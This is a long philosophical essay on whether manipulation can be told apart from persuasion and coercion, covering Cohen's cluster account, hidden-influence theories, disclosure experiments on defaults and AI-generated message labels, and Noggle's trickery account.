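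The amount of pressure does not distinguish manipulation from coercion either. In another of Cohen's examples, a gang member says he will beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. In a second version, a rich man who likes to toy with people offers you a million dollars for them on the spot. You may find the money much harder to resist than the threat, yet we would normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative. If we ranked influences by how much pressure they exert, the offer could therefore rank above the threat, even though the ranking is supposed to put coercion at the top and manipulation in the middle.

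This makes it harder to apply the replies to the sorites, because that paradox requires cases arranged in a single order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the paradox points out that we may be unable to say which of two reddish patches is redder if they differ in both hue and brightness, which is a problem for theories that rank statements by how true they are. Supervaluationists could perhaps adapt by considering every reasonable way of weighting the features, as well as every reasonable place to draw the line.

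But the sceptic can also object that nothing unites the cases we call manipulation, and no theory of vague boundaries answers that objection. Deceiving people and pressuring them may be very different things that we group under one word only because we dislike both. To answer her, the defender has to explain why deception and pressure belong together.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen holds that to see an influence as manipulation is to see the manipulator, metaphorically, as operating a person like a mechanism. In the chapter *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, Cohen lists ten criteria and argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that an influence can meet different subsets of the criteria and still be manipulation. The more criteria it meets, the closer it is to a prototype.

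We can test the criteria on Iago's treatment of Othello, a candidate who wears a good suit to an interview, and a more detailed version of Cohen's example of someone who says, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Cohen observes that these words can be a reminder of a choice's consequences, an attempt at manipulation or an outright threat, depending on small details of the context. In our version, the speaker has been thinking of leaving her partner and half means what she says. She knows he is afraid of being alone, and she waits to say this until the night before he has to decide. The job would be good for both of them.

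| Criterion | Iago | The ultimatum | The interview suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention (to operate the target) | Yes | Partly: she wants to warn him and to frighten him | No |
| Intensity of the intention | Yes | Yes | Partly: he badly wants the job but leaves the panel to judge |
| Getting into the target's head | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | Yes | Yes | Partly: people tend to judge by clothes |
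| Bypassing or subverting rational control | Yes | Partly: the cost is real, but fear makes it hard to weigh | Partly: one smart outfit is weak evidence |
| Non-transparency | Yes | No | No |
| Unwanted effect on the target | Yes | Partly: he is distressed but may gain | No |
| For the influencer's own sake | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Target becomes a pawn in a grand plan | Yes | No | No |
| Influence is unexpected in the situation | Yes | Partly | No |

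Iago meets all ten criteria. The suit clearly meets one and partly meets three. The ultimatum clearly meets three and partly meets five. Two people could agree on how well the ultimatum meets each criterion and still disagree about whether it is manipulative, because one might give more weight to her openness and the other to her timing. Counting criteria will not settle their disagreement, since Cohen does not say how many must be met. He thinks that we recognise manipulation by a kind of perception, and that this perception determines which combinations of criteria qualify.

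An account this flexible might let people see manipulation wherever they like. Cohen's treatment of clothes gives some reason to worry about this. He begins his opening chapter by counting dressing to impress potential collaborators among the manipulations that fill an ordinary morning. Later in the chapter, he writes that we would not normally call it manipulative to dress smartly for an interview, although it might be under certain descriptions. So the suit may be closer to the middle than the table suggests.

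It is much harder to fairly describe the doctor as manipulating her patient when she explains what a drug does and leaves him to think about it. Cohen denies that there is a clear boundary, but this is compatible with clear cases at both ends. He expects people to agree about the paradigm cases of manipulation, however much they argue about the rest.

Cohen (2025) doesn't identify the clear cases by contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion, though. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, he argues that arguments and other kinds of influence are too entangled for that contrast to serve as the test. A defender of the distinction can accept this if she grants that persuasion may come with a kind voice and a reassuring manner. Cohen still gives the contrast a smaller role, since bypassing or subverting rational control is one of his ten criteria.

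It is less certain that the metaphor unifies the cluster. It fits Skinner's students, who used rewards to steer their teacher into the hallway, as one might train an animal. It fits the ultimatum less well, because the woman who gives it tells her partner what she wants, and he can argue back. The sceptic may also suspect that "operating someone like a mechanism" is just a vivid way of expressing disapproval.

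### Agreement or shared disapproval?

The replies so far rely on clear cases, so it matters what our agreement about them is worth. Joel Rudinow wrote in 1978 that everyone he had spoken to knew at once what he meant by manipulation and had examples ready. This suggests an argument from paradigm cases:

1. Competent speakers agree that Iago manipulates Othello, and that a charity worker who explains why people need help does not manipulate her listener.
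2. They also largely agree about new cases that nobody has taught them to classify.
3. The best explanation is that they are responding to a real difference.

A sceptic can accept the agreement but suggest that manipulation may just be influence we don't want. Weeds are a similar case. Gardeners largely agree about which plants are weeds, and they can classify a plant they have never seen before, yet weeds share no botanical feature that other plants lack. Gardeners agree because weeds are plants they don't want, and they want similar things.

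Anne Barnhill gives this suggestion some support in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). She suspects that people who complain of online manipulation generally have no specific notion in mind and use the word for influence that seems problematic in some vaguely defined way. She thinks they may instead be using it for a cluster of different problems.

If the word only expressed disapproval, however, we would expect people to use it whenever they disapproved of an influence, and they don't. Most people would condemn the gang member more strongly than the rich man, but would call only the rich man manipulative. They also use the word for conduct they approve of, such as the interrogator's treatment of the terrorist. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, gives the example of someone who manipulates a spouse to reduce serious risks to the spouse's health.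 Cohen can pick out cases of manipulation even though he thinks much of it is a harmless social lubricant.

The sceptic might answer that we dislike the interrogator's method even when we are glad he used it, and that this dislike differs in kind from our dislike of a robber. That may be true, but she then has to explain the difference. If she says it is a dislike of people who influence others in a certain way, she has begun to describe the distinction whose existence she doubted.

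The defender still has to finish describing how the two cases differ. She can point out that Iago planted the handkerchief, knows there is no affair, and poses as Othello's friend, while the charity worker describes people who would need help whether or not she mentioned them. We can establish all of this before deciding whether either of them did anything wrong. But Iago also differs from the charity worker in being malicious, envious and a soldier, and we cannot tell from a single pair of cases which differences matter.

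More closely matched pairs are better evidence. In pitch 1 and pitch 100, the same salesman speaks to the same customer in the same tone and wants the same commission. The only difference is how far the figure is from the truth, so that must explain our different reactions. The doctor who explains and the doctor who intimidates differ instead in how much pressure they put on the patient. In each pair we can name a descriptive difference that explains our verdicts. Since the difference is not the same in both pairs, the argument from paradigm cases does not show that manipulation is a single thing, and Ackerman's problem remains.

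The defender also has to avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence. That definition would guarantee that the distinction matters morally, but it would concede the sceptic's point, because the line between persuasion and manipulation would then only reflect our moral verdicts. Wood also objects that a word whose meaning already includes condemnation cannot give us a reason to condemn anything. If "manipulation" instead means something like exploiting a person's worries with an exaggerated claim, two people arguing about pitch 45 can agree that the salesman did this and then discuss how bad it was. Wood recommends the same approach to "coercion" and "exploitation".

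His objection does not rule out every definition that makes manipulation sound bad. As Noggle explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation can be defined partly in terms of deception, for example, which we have independent reasons to object to. Such a definition would help explain why the word is usually a criticism, without making every case wrong by definition.

An intermediate possibility is that "manipulative" is like "cruel" and "generous", which always carry an evaluation but also describe what someone did. Philosophers call the concepts such words express "thick". Sunstein denies that manipulation is a thick concept, because a manipulative act might be good. Jongepier and Klenk leave the question open in their survey of the field, and the defender can too. Calling a coach cruel condemns him, but we can still say what he does that a merely strict coach does not,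 such as humiliating the slowest runner for his own amusement. The sceptic needs "manipulative" to be more like "weed", which marks a plant as unwanted without describing it.

### Managing without an exact definition

Barnhill thinks philosophers who want to help with practical problems should spend less time deciding what really is manipulation. One of her examples is Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, which built a database of people who might vote for him. The database recorded the issues they cared about most, and the campaign contacted them with information about his positions on those issues. Barnhill asks us to assume that all the messages were true and informative.

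On Faden and Beauchamp's account of psychological manipulation, the campaign did not manipulate these voters, because it influenced them by improving their understanding. On other accounts the answer is less clear, since the voters heard only about policies they were likely to agree with, and perhaps they should have considered a wider range. But people give politics limited attention, and the messages may have directed it to what mattered most to them. So we can know what the campaign did and still disagree about whether it manipulated the voters, partly because we have different accounts of manipulation and partly because we differ on how much a voter ought to know.

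Barnhill doubts that philosophers will settle on one account of manipulation, and she thinks applying several at once may confuse policy discussions more than it helps them. She also worries about harmful influence that doesn't meet the chosen definition. If manipulation had to be covert, an advertisement that openly stirred up racist fears would not count, and it might drop out of the discussion even though the people who called it manipulative were right that something was wrong with it.

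Barnhill suggests asking instead which feature of the influence prompted the complaint. It may have misled people, worked without their noticing, played on a weakness, or overloaded them with information. The moral questions are then whether that feature is a problem in this situation and whether preventing it would be justified. Barnhill insists that calling the influence "manipulation" does not settle these questions, since manipulation may be harmless, or wrong but not something that anyone should prevent.

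This concedes to the sceptic that we could get by without the word. But each of Barnhill's questions picks out a difference between influences that exists whether or not we disapprove of it. She also acknowledges that philosophers' accounts of manipulation are a good source of such questions. They give us reason to ask whether the campaign misled people, but not which day it contacted them.

Sunstein takes a similarly practical view. His 2025 book offers two quite different accounts of manipulation, and he doubts that any single definition will cover every case. He intends his preferred definitions to capture an important set of cases. He also wants to define manipulation before judging when it is wrong.

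Sunstein's working definition from 2016 is vague by design. It says that influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage reflection and deliberation. "To the extent that" allows for degrees, so one pitch can be more manipulative than another even if there is no point at which manipulation begins. "Sufficiently" sets a standard that depends on the situation. As Barnhill explains, if you shout "ouch!" when someone steps on your toe, you make him feel bad without inviting him to deliberate, but the situation didn't call for deliberation. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Sunstein wrote that the word "sufficiently" leaves "a degree of ambiguity and openness, and properly so".

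That seems right for borderline cases, since a confident verdict on the ultimatum would be unjustified. The definition has more trouble with the insulation salesman. In pitch 100, the pensioner might carefully work out how soon a saving of £595 a year would cover the cost. The salesman has then engaged her ability to deliberate, but has given her a false number to use. One could reply that he has not engaged it *sufficiently*, but then *sufficiently* has to cover the accuracy of the information as well as the amount of thought. Another option is to leave pitch 100 to the law on deception, and Sunstein does discuss lies and deception separately.

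Lawmakers may not need to settle the borderline cases of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition will do if it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. One case in his book is a beach hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night!" without mentioning another $90 in compulsory fees. A legislature could require hotels to include such fees in the first price they show. This rule would be fairly precise even though the concern behind it is vague, and a court could apply it without ruling on what manipulation is. The legislature would still have to explain why it was regulating hidden fees and not attractive photographs of the beach. It could say that a guest who sees $200 will think the hotel is cheaper than an honest competitor charging $250,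 when it costs $40 more.

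## Hidden influence, and whether disclosure removes manipulation

A guest who books the $200 room makes a mistake because of something she cannot see. On one influential account, something similar is true of everyone who falls for manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that works by exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. If they are right, the defender can say exactly how manipulation differs from persuasion, and telling people what is influencing them would be an obvious way to prevent manipulation.

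### What makes an influence hidden

On this account, an influence is covert if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. A vulnerability is whatever makes her decisions easy to steer. It may be a bias that most people share, like preferring an option described by its survival rate to the same option described by its death rate, or something personal, like a debt or a fear of being alone. The influence must also be intentional, so a shopper who buys soup because of a cold draught hasn't been manipulated.

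One of their examples comes from a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, Facebook could tell from young people's posts, pictures and other activity when they felt "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that it targeted advertisements in this way. But suppose a company did, and a fourteen-year-old saw an advertisement for a diet shake on the evening she felt worst about herself. She would know it was an advertisement and that someone wanted her money, but not why it had appeared just then.

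*Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer paper by the same three writers, treats hiddenness as the essential element. On their account, manipulators exploit vulnerabilities to make hidden influence work, and the more closely they tailor that influence to one person, the more the writers think we should worry. They also hold that an attempt at manipulation, like an attempt at deception, counts as the real thing only if it succeeds. Because it is often impossible to know what went on in a particular person's head, they suggest that critics focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

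Their test is whether you are aware of the influence, not whether you respond to it rationally. They think someone can influence you irrationally without manipulating you, and can also manipulate you into a rational decision. So they don't need to claim that persuasion is free of non-rational influence, the claim the purity argument attacked.

### Part authors of their own lives

The sceptic says that people are never free of influences they did not choose. Susser and colleagues agree, and call the uninfluenced chooser a fiction. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person is "part author of his own life". Other people and circumstances write a good deal of it too. Their reply to the ubiquity objection then runs as follows:

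1. Countless influences affect everyone's decisions.
2. A person remains part author of a decision if she can notice an influence, understand it and allow for it, so that her own reasons settle the matter.
3. She can do this with most ordinary influences.
4. She cannot do it with an influence that someone has hidden from her.
5. So manipulation takes away her part authorship, and most ordinary influence does not.

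The reply works well for many of the sceptic's examples. A patient can tell that his doctor is speaking calmly to calm him. A woman whose date is wearing cologne knows roughly why men wear it. If she likes him, she can count the cologne among her reasons or decide that it shouldn't count for much.

The case of the doctor who quotes only the survival rate is harder. Her patient probably doesn't know that hearing the death rate would have made surgery less attractive to him, and he would be unlikely to discover this by asking himself why he agreed. If she quoted the survival rate out of habit, nobody manipulated him, because nobody intended to influence him that way. If she chose it for its effect, then on this account she seems to have manipulated him. Similarly, Susser and colleagues find it plausible that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is manipulative, though they add that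 the benefits may justify it.

But the patient is just as unaware of the effect when the doctor speaks out of habit. If part authorship depends on being able to notice an influence and allow for it, he loses as much of it when the influence is accidental as when it is deliberate. *Online Manipulation* answers that people expect some causes of their decisions to lie outside their awareness, but do not expect anyone to meddle with those causes on purpose. They assume, and should be able to assume, that nobody is secretly staging their lives, as happens to the man in the film *The Truman Show*, who does not know that his whole life is a television programme.

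That explains why the patient might resent the doctor's choice of figure more than her habit. It also changes the reply, because he now has a complaint that someone has secretly intervened in his decision, whether or not he would have been any better at noticing an accidental influence. Susser and colleagues accept something close to this when they say that manipulation need not change what the target does. They quote T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. If a decorator secretly steered him to the sofa he would have bought anyway, he would still have lost some control over the choice.

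### Cigarette warnings and reliable assumptions

Cass Sunstein, whose own definition does not mention hiddenness, accepts that manipulation is usually hidden but thinks the idea is too hard to spell out to serve as a definition. Nobody sees everything that shapes her choices. Most people know little about their own psychology, and even less about how their options came to be there. Anyone who defines manipulation as hidden influence must therefore say which facts have to be visible. Sunstein's example is the graphic warnings that some governments require on cigarette packets. If a government that requires a picture of a diseased lung must also explain the psychological mechanism that makes the picture effective, nearly every influence counts as manipulative. If it need not, defenders of the definition must explain why that fact can stay hidden when others cannot.

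In reply, Susser and colleagues say that people cope with their ignorance by making reliable assumptions. Without being taught how fear works, an average smoker who sees the picture of the lung can guess that the health authorities want her to stop, and that the picture is meant to inform her and to frighten or disgust her. The influence would be hidden if it undermined those assumptions. Susser and colleagues think that she and the rest of the public would rightly feel manipulated if they later learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that people would drink instead of smoking.

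This makes hiddenness depend partly on social expectations, so the same influence can be hidden in one place and open in another. In a country where house sellers always mention damp, a seller who keeps quiet about it misleads the buyer, but the same silence may mislead nobody where buyers expect to pay for their own survey. Hiddenness need not be arbitrary just because it depends on local custom, since there is still a real difference between a buyer who has a false idea of the house and one who doesn't.

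But expectations can also change for the worse. If companies often timed advertisements to people's low moods, everyone might come to assume that they did. The practice would then no longer undermine any assumption, and it might seem to stop being manipulative merely because it had become common. One could reply that people are *entitled* to assume that nobody is doing this, whatever they have learned to expect. But then we have to decide what people owe one another before we can say what is hidden, which brings the account closer to defining manipulation as wrongful influence. A better reply is that a lot stays hidden even from people who are suspicious in general. The girl who sees the diet shake may believe that companies track moods and still have no idea that one of them is responding to hers tonight.

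The story about the alcohol lobby raises a different doubt. The smoker was wrong about who was behind the picture and what they hoped to gain, but the picture showed what smoking can do to a lung, and she had as much reason to quit as before. She can complain about the bribery and about being used in someone's sales plan, but it is less obvious that she should consider her decision to quit any less her own.

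### Two martinis, a guilt trip and a rival's drink

Susser and colleagues support their account with two stories about a lover of martinis who ought not to drink. In the first, her friends don't want to feel like lushes themselves, so they parade the finest martinis in front of her until she has one. Susser and colleagues say that these friends tempted her but did not manipulate her, because she could see what they were doing. In the second, some other friends know that she is planning an evening of drinking and that she worries about her weight. They share articles online about the calories in alcohol, knowing that she will probably see them. She reads the articles and decides not to drink, which even she agrees is the better decision. Susser and colleagues say that these friends did manipulate her, because they secretly inserted themselves into her deliberation.

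The verdict on the calorie articles is hard to reconcile with the distinction the account is supposed to draw. The friends intended to change her mind, used only reasons to do so, and succeeded because she recognised those reasons. That arguably meets all four of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for persuasion, which they claim are together sufficient. If the friends both persuaded and manipulated her, the two categories overlap. The defender could add that persuasion must be open, but then a father who leaves a good book about climate change where his daughter will find it does not persuade her, however carefully she weighs its arguments.

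It does matter that she did not know her friends had selected the articles. Had she known, she might have wondered whether they had left out anything more favourable to martinis. She would have a serious complaint if the articles were one-sided. If they were accurate and she would have found nothing to counter them, her friends' secrecy was perhaps a little sly, but it did not distort her decision.

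Other philosophers have described manipulation that nobody hides. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* quotes two of the best-known examples. In Anne Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels the trip. In Moti Gorin's example, Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of what he is trying to do. During a stressful period she gives in, misses days at work and loses the promotion.

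Susser and colleagues deny that either case is manipulation. If the target could not resist the guilt or the temptation, they say, the influencer coerced her. If she could have resisted but didn't, she acted on bad reasons. They think the decision remained hers either way, because she knew how she was being influenced.

This is fairly convincing about Janice. She may well think, "He always does this," and cancel anyway because she can't bear to worry him. Her parents' fear is a real consideration, and perhaps she gave it too much weight. But this describes only Janice's reasoning. Mike kept repeating himself because he expected it to make her feel worse, and it gave her no new information about New York.

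The answer does not fit Wilson well. Coercion, as the paper explains it, removes every acceptable alternative. Wilson had an excellent alternative, staying sober, and Adams did nothing to make it less acceptable. Even if her craving was too strong to resist, he did not coerce her in that sense. She also need not have acted on a bad reason, since she may have seen no reason to drink at all. The paper does discuss weakness of will in the first martini story, where it says that someone who struggles with temptation and loses has still made the choice herself. That is true, but it is also true of a person who acts on a lie. Adams chose drink because he expected Wilson to give in to temptation against her own judgment.

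The account also has trouble with the doctor who intimidates her patient. Her displeasure is visible, and it works only because the patient notices it, so hiddenness cannot distinguish her from the doctor who explains. The account handles Iago better, because he would have failed if Othello had known where the handkerchief came from.

Susser and colleagues accept similar consequences when they discuss Uber, which sends drivers messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" to keep them on the road. They judge that these messages are not manipulative, because they are neither hidden nor closely targeted at particular drivers. They do object to maps that mix up current and predicted demand, and they would object to the messages if Uber secretly timed them to a driver's unpaid bills. These distinctions are sensible, and a driver would want to know about the map and the timing. But if a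 driver felt that the messages were playing on his fondness for round numbers, the fact that he had noticed would not reassure him.

Some philosophers have tried to rescue the account by requiring only that the manipulator hide his intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this view to Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield. The revised account covers false friends like Iago, who hides his purpose but not his efforts to influence Othello. But it does not cover Adams, who is open about his purpose, or the encyclopedia's example of a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone.

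### Klenk's objections and the demarcation dilemma

Klenk points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. His example is a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride by asking him to imagine what his colleagues will think. If the buyer notices the tactic, the hidden influence account implies that the salesman didn't manipulate him. Klenk finds this odd, because whether the salesman manipulates should depend on what the salesman does. He also worries that the account makes victims partly responsible. If they can prevent manipulation by being more alert, it may seem that they ought to, and governments may educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

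The conceptual part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because many verbs apply only when an attempt succeeds. If you see through a lie, the liar has tried and failed to deceive you, and we can still condemn him for trying. Susser and colleagues can say the same about the salesman, and their notion of a manipulative practice lets them criticise his method however well it worked. It also doesn't follow that his victims are to blame, any more than a householder is to blame for a burglary that a better lock would have stopped. But the concern about policy remains. A regulator who believes that awareness removes manipulation will tend to prescribe warnings and media lessons, so it matters a good deal whether those work.

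Klenk does see why hiddenness is attractive. Without it, he thinks, a defender of the distinction faces what he calls the demarcation dilemma:

1. Suppose that someone manipulates a target openly.
2. The target either goes along willingly or does not.
3. If she goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence.
4. If she does not go along willingly, she is not properly acting at all, and the influence is coercion.
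5. So manipulation that is not hidden threatens to disappear as a separate category.

Anyone who holds that manipulation is always hidden avoids this argument, because they never have to classify open manipulation. Klenk cannot avoid it this way, because he thinks that open manipulation plainly exists. The result would support the sceptic, because manipulation would consist of some persuasion we dislike and some coercion we underestimate.

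The argument fails because "willingly" can mean either that the target had an acceptable alternative or that she was convinced. The intimidated patient had an acceptable alternative but agreed without being convinced, so he was not coerced, but the influence on him is still objectionable. The same is true of Wilson. The claim that open targets are either coerced or moved by bad reasons leaves out cases like these. Klenk avoids the dilemma by defining manipulation as influence by someone who does not care whether his method reveals reasons to the target, but a defender can resist the dilemma without accepting that definition.

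Klenk also describes cases of open influence in which knowing about the influence doesn't seem to help people resist it. In one, Zaire, a marketing expert who has never planned to have children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money. She does her best to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision. A wartime example, which Klenk takes from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, is less persuasive. Japanese propagandists promise to treat Black American soldiers well if they defect. The Black soldiers know that this is a trick, but the propagandists hope that the white soldiers won't realize that the Black soldiers know. The trick is not fully open, because it depends on the white soldiers not knowing what the Black soldiers believe.

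Klenk has also attacked the link between manipulation and autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps its users question social conventions and live by their own considered goals. Cordula, an enthusiastic user, stops seeing several old friends, trains for a triathlon, and endorses all of it on reflection. Klenk and Hancock say that she meets the usual conditions for autonomy but seems manipulated. However, the app is open about what it does, so a defender of the hidden influence account would deny that it manipulates her. Many people would agree, and would explain their unease by the fact that she dropped her friends.

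### Does awareness let people allow for an influence?

The case of Zaire challenges a premise on which the whole account depends. According to *Online Manipulation*, as soon as we become conscious of someone else's influence, "we incorporate that influence into our own decision-making". This could mean that the influence becomes one more fact the target can think about, which is almost trivially true and compatible with the influence working just as well as before. But the reply to the ubiquity objection succeeds only if awareness lets people correct for the influence, at least roughly, so that their own reasons can settle the matter.

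Whether disclosure removes manipulation is partly a question for experiments. Many people have assumed that defaults, the options that take effect unless someone changes them, work only because nobody notices them. Rea, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, summarises the argument that people who knew about a default would resist or even reject it. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with hypothetical advance directives, documents in which people say what care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. Some directives had answers already ticked that favoured comfort, and others had answers ticked that favoured prolonging life as far as possible, even if that meant more pain.

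The experimenters told some participants about the defaults before they filled in the form. They told the others afterwards and then let them revise their answers. According to *Warning*, a talk by Hagmann (2014) about the same study, the disclosure described the study as research on defaults and told participants that they might receive either version. This ruled out one innocent explanation, that people took the ticked answers as advice, but the effect of the defaults persisted.

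*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) tested disclosures of a default's possible influence and of its purpose. The 480 participants could contribute money to reducing carbon emissions. Some saw no preselected amount, and the rest saw a default amount. Some of those who saw the default also read that it might influence their decision, some read that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, and some read both. The default raised contributions, and none of these messages significantly changed its effect.

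Neither study shows that people *cannot* resist a default they know about. Perhaps some participants noticed the default and left it alone because they saw no harm in it. Someone with no firm view about how much to give to a climate fund may be happy to accept the default amount. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out a small effect. But opposite defaults still led people to different choices after a warning, even about how they would want to die. So we can't assume that people who know about an influence will correct for it.

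One reason may be that correcting for an influence takes more than knowing about it. In a familiar optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows the illusion still sees unequal lines, but she can answer correctly because she knows they are equal. A participant who reads that a default "might influence" him, however, has never made the choice without the default, so to correct for it he would have to work out what he would have chosen.

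In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether disclosing that an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

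This result differs in kind from the evidence that awareness is useless. A ticked box gives nobody a reason to prefer comfort to a longer life, but an argument about student athletes may be good whoever wrote it, and in that case a reader who ignores the label is doing nothing wrong. Still, the experiment shows that a label may leave a message's influence almost unchanged even when people believe the label, which is a reason to doubt that such labels will protect readers from bad arguments.

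Labels can also make people adjust in the wrong way. Altay and Gilardi, in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made* (2024), ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Readers took the label into account, but they used it to distrust true headlines along with false ones, which a part author of her own beliefs would not want to do.

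People apparently don't need to be aware of an influence to resist it either. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, question the common assumption that anyone who wants nudges to be easy to resist has reason to make them transparent. A customer who hates salad will easily walk past it, even if she doesn't know why it is at eye level.

### Four things that a disclosure can reveal

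The disclosures in these experiments gave people quite different information. A disclosure can reveal that someone is trying to influence you, who they are, what they want, or how the influence works. The table applies these distinctions to the main cases.

| Case | That someone is influencing her | Who | To what end | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette warning from the health authorities | Known | Known | Known | Roughly known |
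| The same warning, secretly bought by the alcohol lobby | Known | Hidden | Hidden | Roughly known |
| Friends' articles about calories | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Default on an advance directive, after the warning | Known | Known | Known | Partly known |
| Policy message with an AI label | Fairly obvious | Partly known: the label names the writer, not whoever is using it | Not stated | Not stated |
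| Adams offering Wilson drinks | Known | Known | Known | Known |

Adams's row shows why disclosure can't remove all manipulation. Adams has already told Wilson that he is trying to make her relapse, so a label could give her no new facts.

In the other cases, the kind of disclosure that would help depends on what the concealment kept the target from knowing. Someone who relies on advice needs to know about the adviser's interests. A patient whose doctor earns a commission on a drug can ask for a second opinion once he knows about the commission, even if he knows nothing about psychology. But knowing who benefits does not help him with the survival rate, which would sway him in the same way even if his surgeon had nothing to gain.

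Luc Bovens also distinguishes disclosures by how specific they are. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), he imagines a government that wants to reduce obesity and splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. If the government announced in advance that it would use such pictures, the public would know what type of influence it was using, which Bovens calls type interference transparency. But viewers could not tell when a particular picture was affecting them, so they would lack token interference transparency, which concerns each individual use. They would have to trust that nobody also spliced in advertisements for the governing party before the next election.

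A cafeteria could provide token transparency by putting up a sign next to the salad explaining its position. Bovens thinks requiring such signs would be too demanding, because nudges tend to work best "in the dark". He requires only that a watchful person could identify each nudge and its purpose, a standard that the cafeteria meets but the subliminal carrots do not. This standard protects people who never agreed to the policy, since any of them could expose a government that went too far.

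Susser and colleagues use a similar test, asking whether the target could easily become aware of the influence if she tried, yet they find the cafeteria plausibly manipulative. The disagreement comes from what the customer is supposed to notice. Anyone can see that the salad is at eye level, but it is much harder to see that its position is the reason you picked it up. Bovens's test is a good one for holding a government to account, because one observant customer can complain on behalf of everybody, but it does much less to show that the other customers' choices are their own. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* likewise argues that a nudge may be unacceptable even if it satisfies John Rawls's publicity principle, which roughly forbids a government to adopt policies that it could not defend in public.

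The defence built on part authorship therefore needs token transparency about how an influence works, in a form that the target can use. Telling the fourteen-year-old "This advertisement is personalised" would not be enough, but "You are seeing this now because you seem to feel like a failure" would give her a reason to distrust her sudden interest in diet shakes. An experiment on targeted advertising supports the idea that knowledge has to relate to the person to be usable. *Boosting People's Ability to Detect Microtargeted Advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) found that simply describing the personality trait that advertisers were targeting did not help people recognise which advertisements were aimed at them. When people instead completed a short questionnaire about their own level of that trait, their accuracy rose by up to 26 percentage points. Recognising that an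 advertisement is targeted is a first step towards resisting it, but it is not enough, as Zaire's case shows.

Disclosure can also be a means of manipulation. *Transparency as Manipulation?* (Wang 2022) discusses the FICO score, which most American lenders use to decide who is creditworthy. The public can find out what the score rewards, such as paying bills on time. Wang argues that this openness teaches people to treat the scoring system's standards as natural and objective, so they try to meet them and stop asking whether the system is fair. That makes them better customers for the lenders.

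Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, doubts that publishing accurate information about an unfair system makes anyone worse off, since the system was already unfair and hiding it would hardly help. But he agrees that transparency can be manipulative, and thinks it is when a company chooses how to disclose for some purpose other than revealing reasons to its users, such as pleasing a regulator or making people like the product. He even applies this to a company that explains its algorithm in videos to win favour, though videos may be the most helpful format. That seems too strict, because a user who learns from a clear video how to improve her credit score has gained what she needed, even if the company made the video to win her favour.

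Klenk's positive suggestion is more useful. He notes that simply telling people that an advertisement is personalised has little effect on their decisions, and concludes that a disclosure has to engage with their point of view to reveal reasons to them. Often the best way to do so is to supply the missing fact and say nothing about influence. A doctor who warns her patient that a survival rate tends to make surgery sound attractive leaves him to guess how much to discount it. She would help him more by telling him that ten patients in a hundred die. The insulation salesman could admit that he chooses his figures for their effect, but the pensioner would learn more from hearing that she will save £100.

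## Manipulation as trickery

The true figure would help the pensioner because it would correct a false belief. According to the trickery account, the salesman was manipulative because he gave her that false belief, and he would have been just as manipulative if he had admitted he wanted a commission. The best-known version comes from Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions*, which starts from the idea that manipulators lead people astray.

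### Standards for beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle pictures a manipulator as adjusting someone's "psychological levers". The three main levers are belief, desire and emotion, and people try to keep each of them close to an ideal:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those that are relevant to the matter in hand.
- Desires should match a person's beliefs about what she has most reason to do.
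- Emotions should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation, and make things stand out only as much as they matter.

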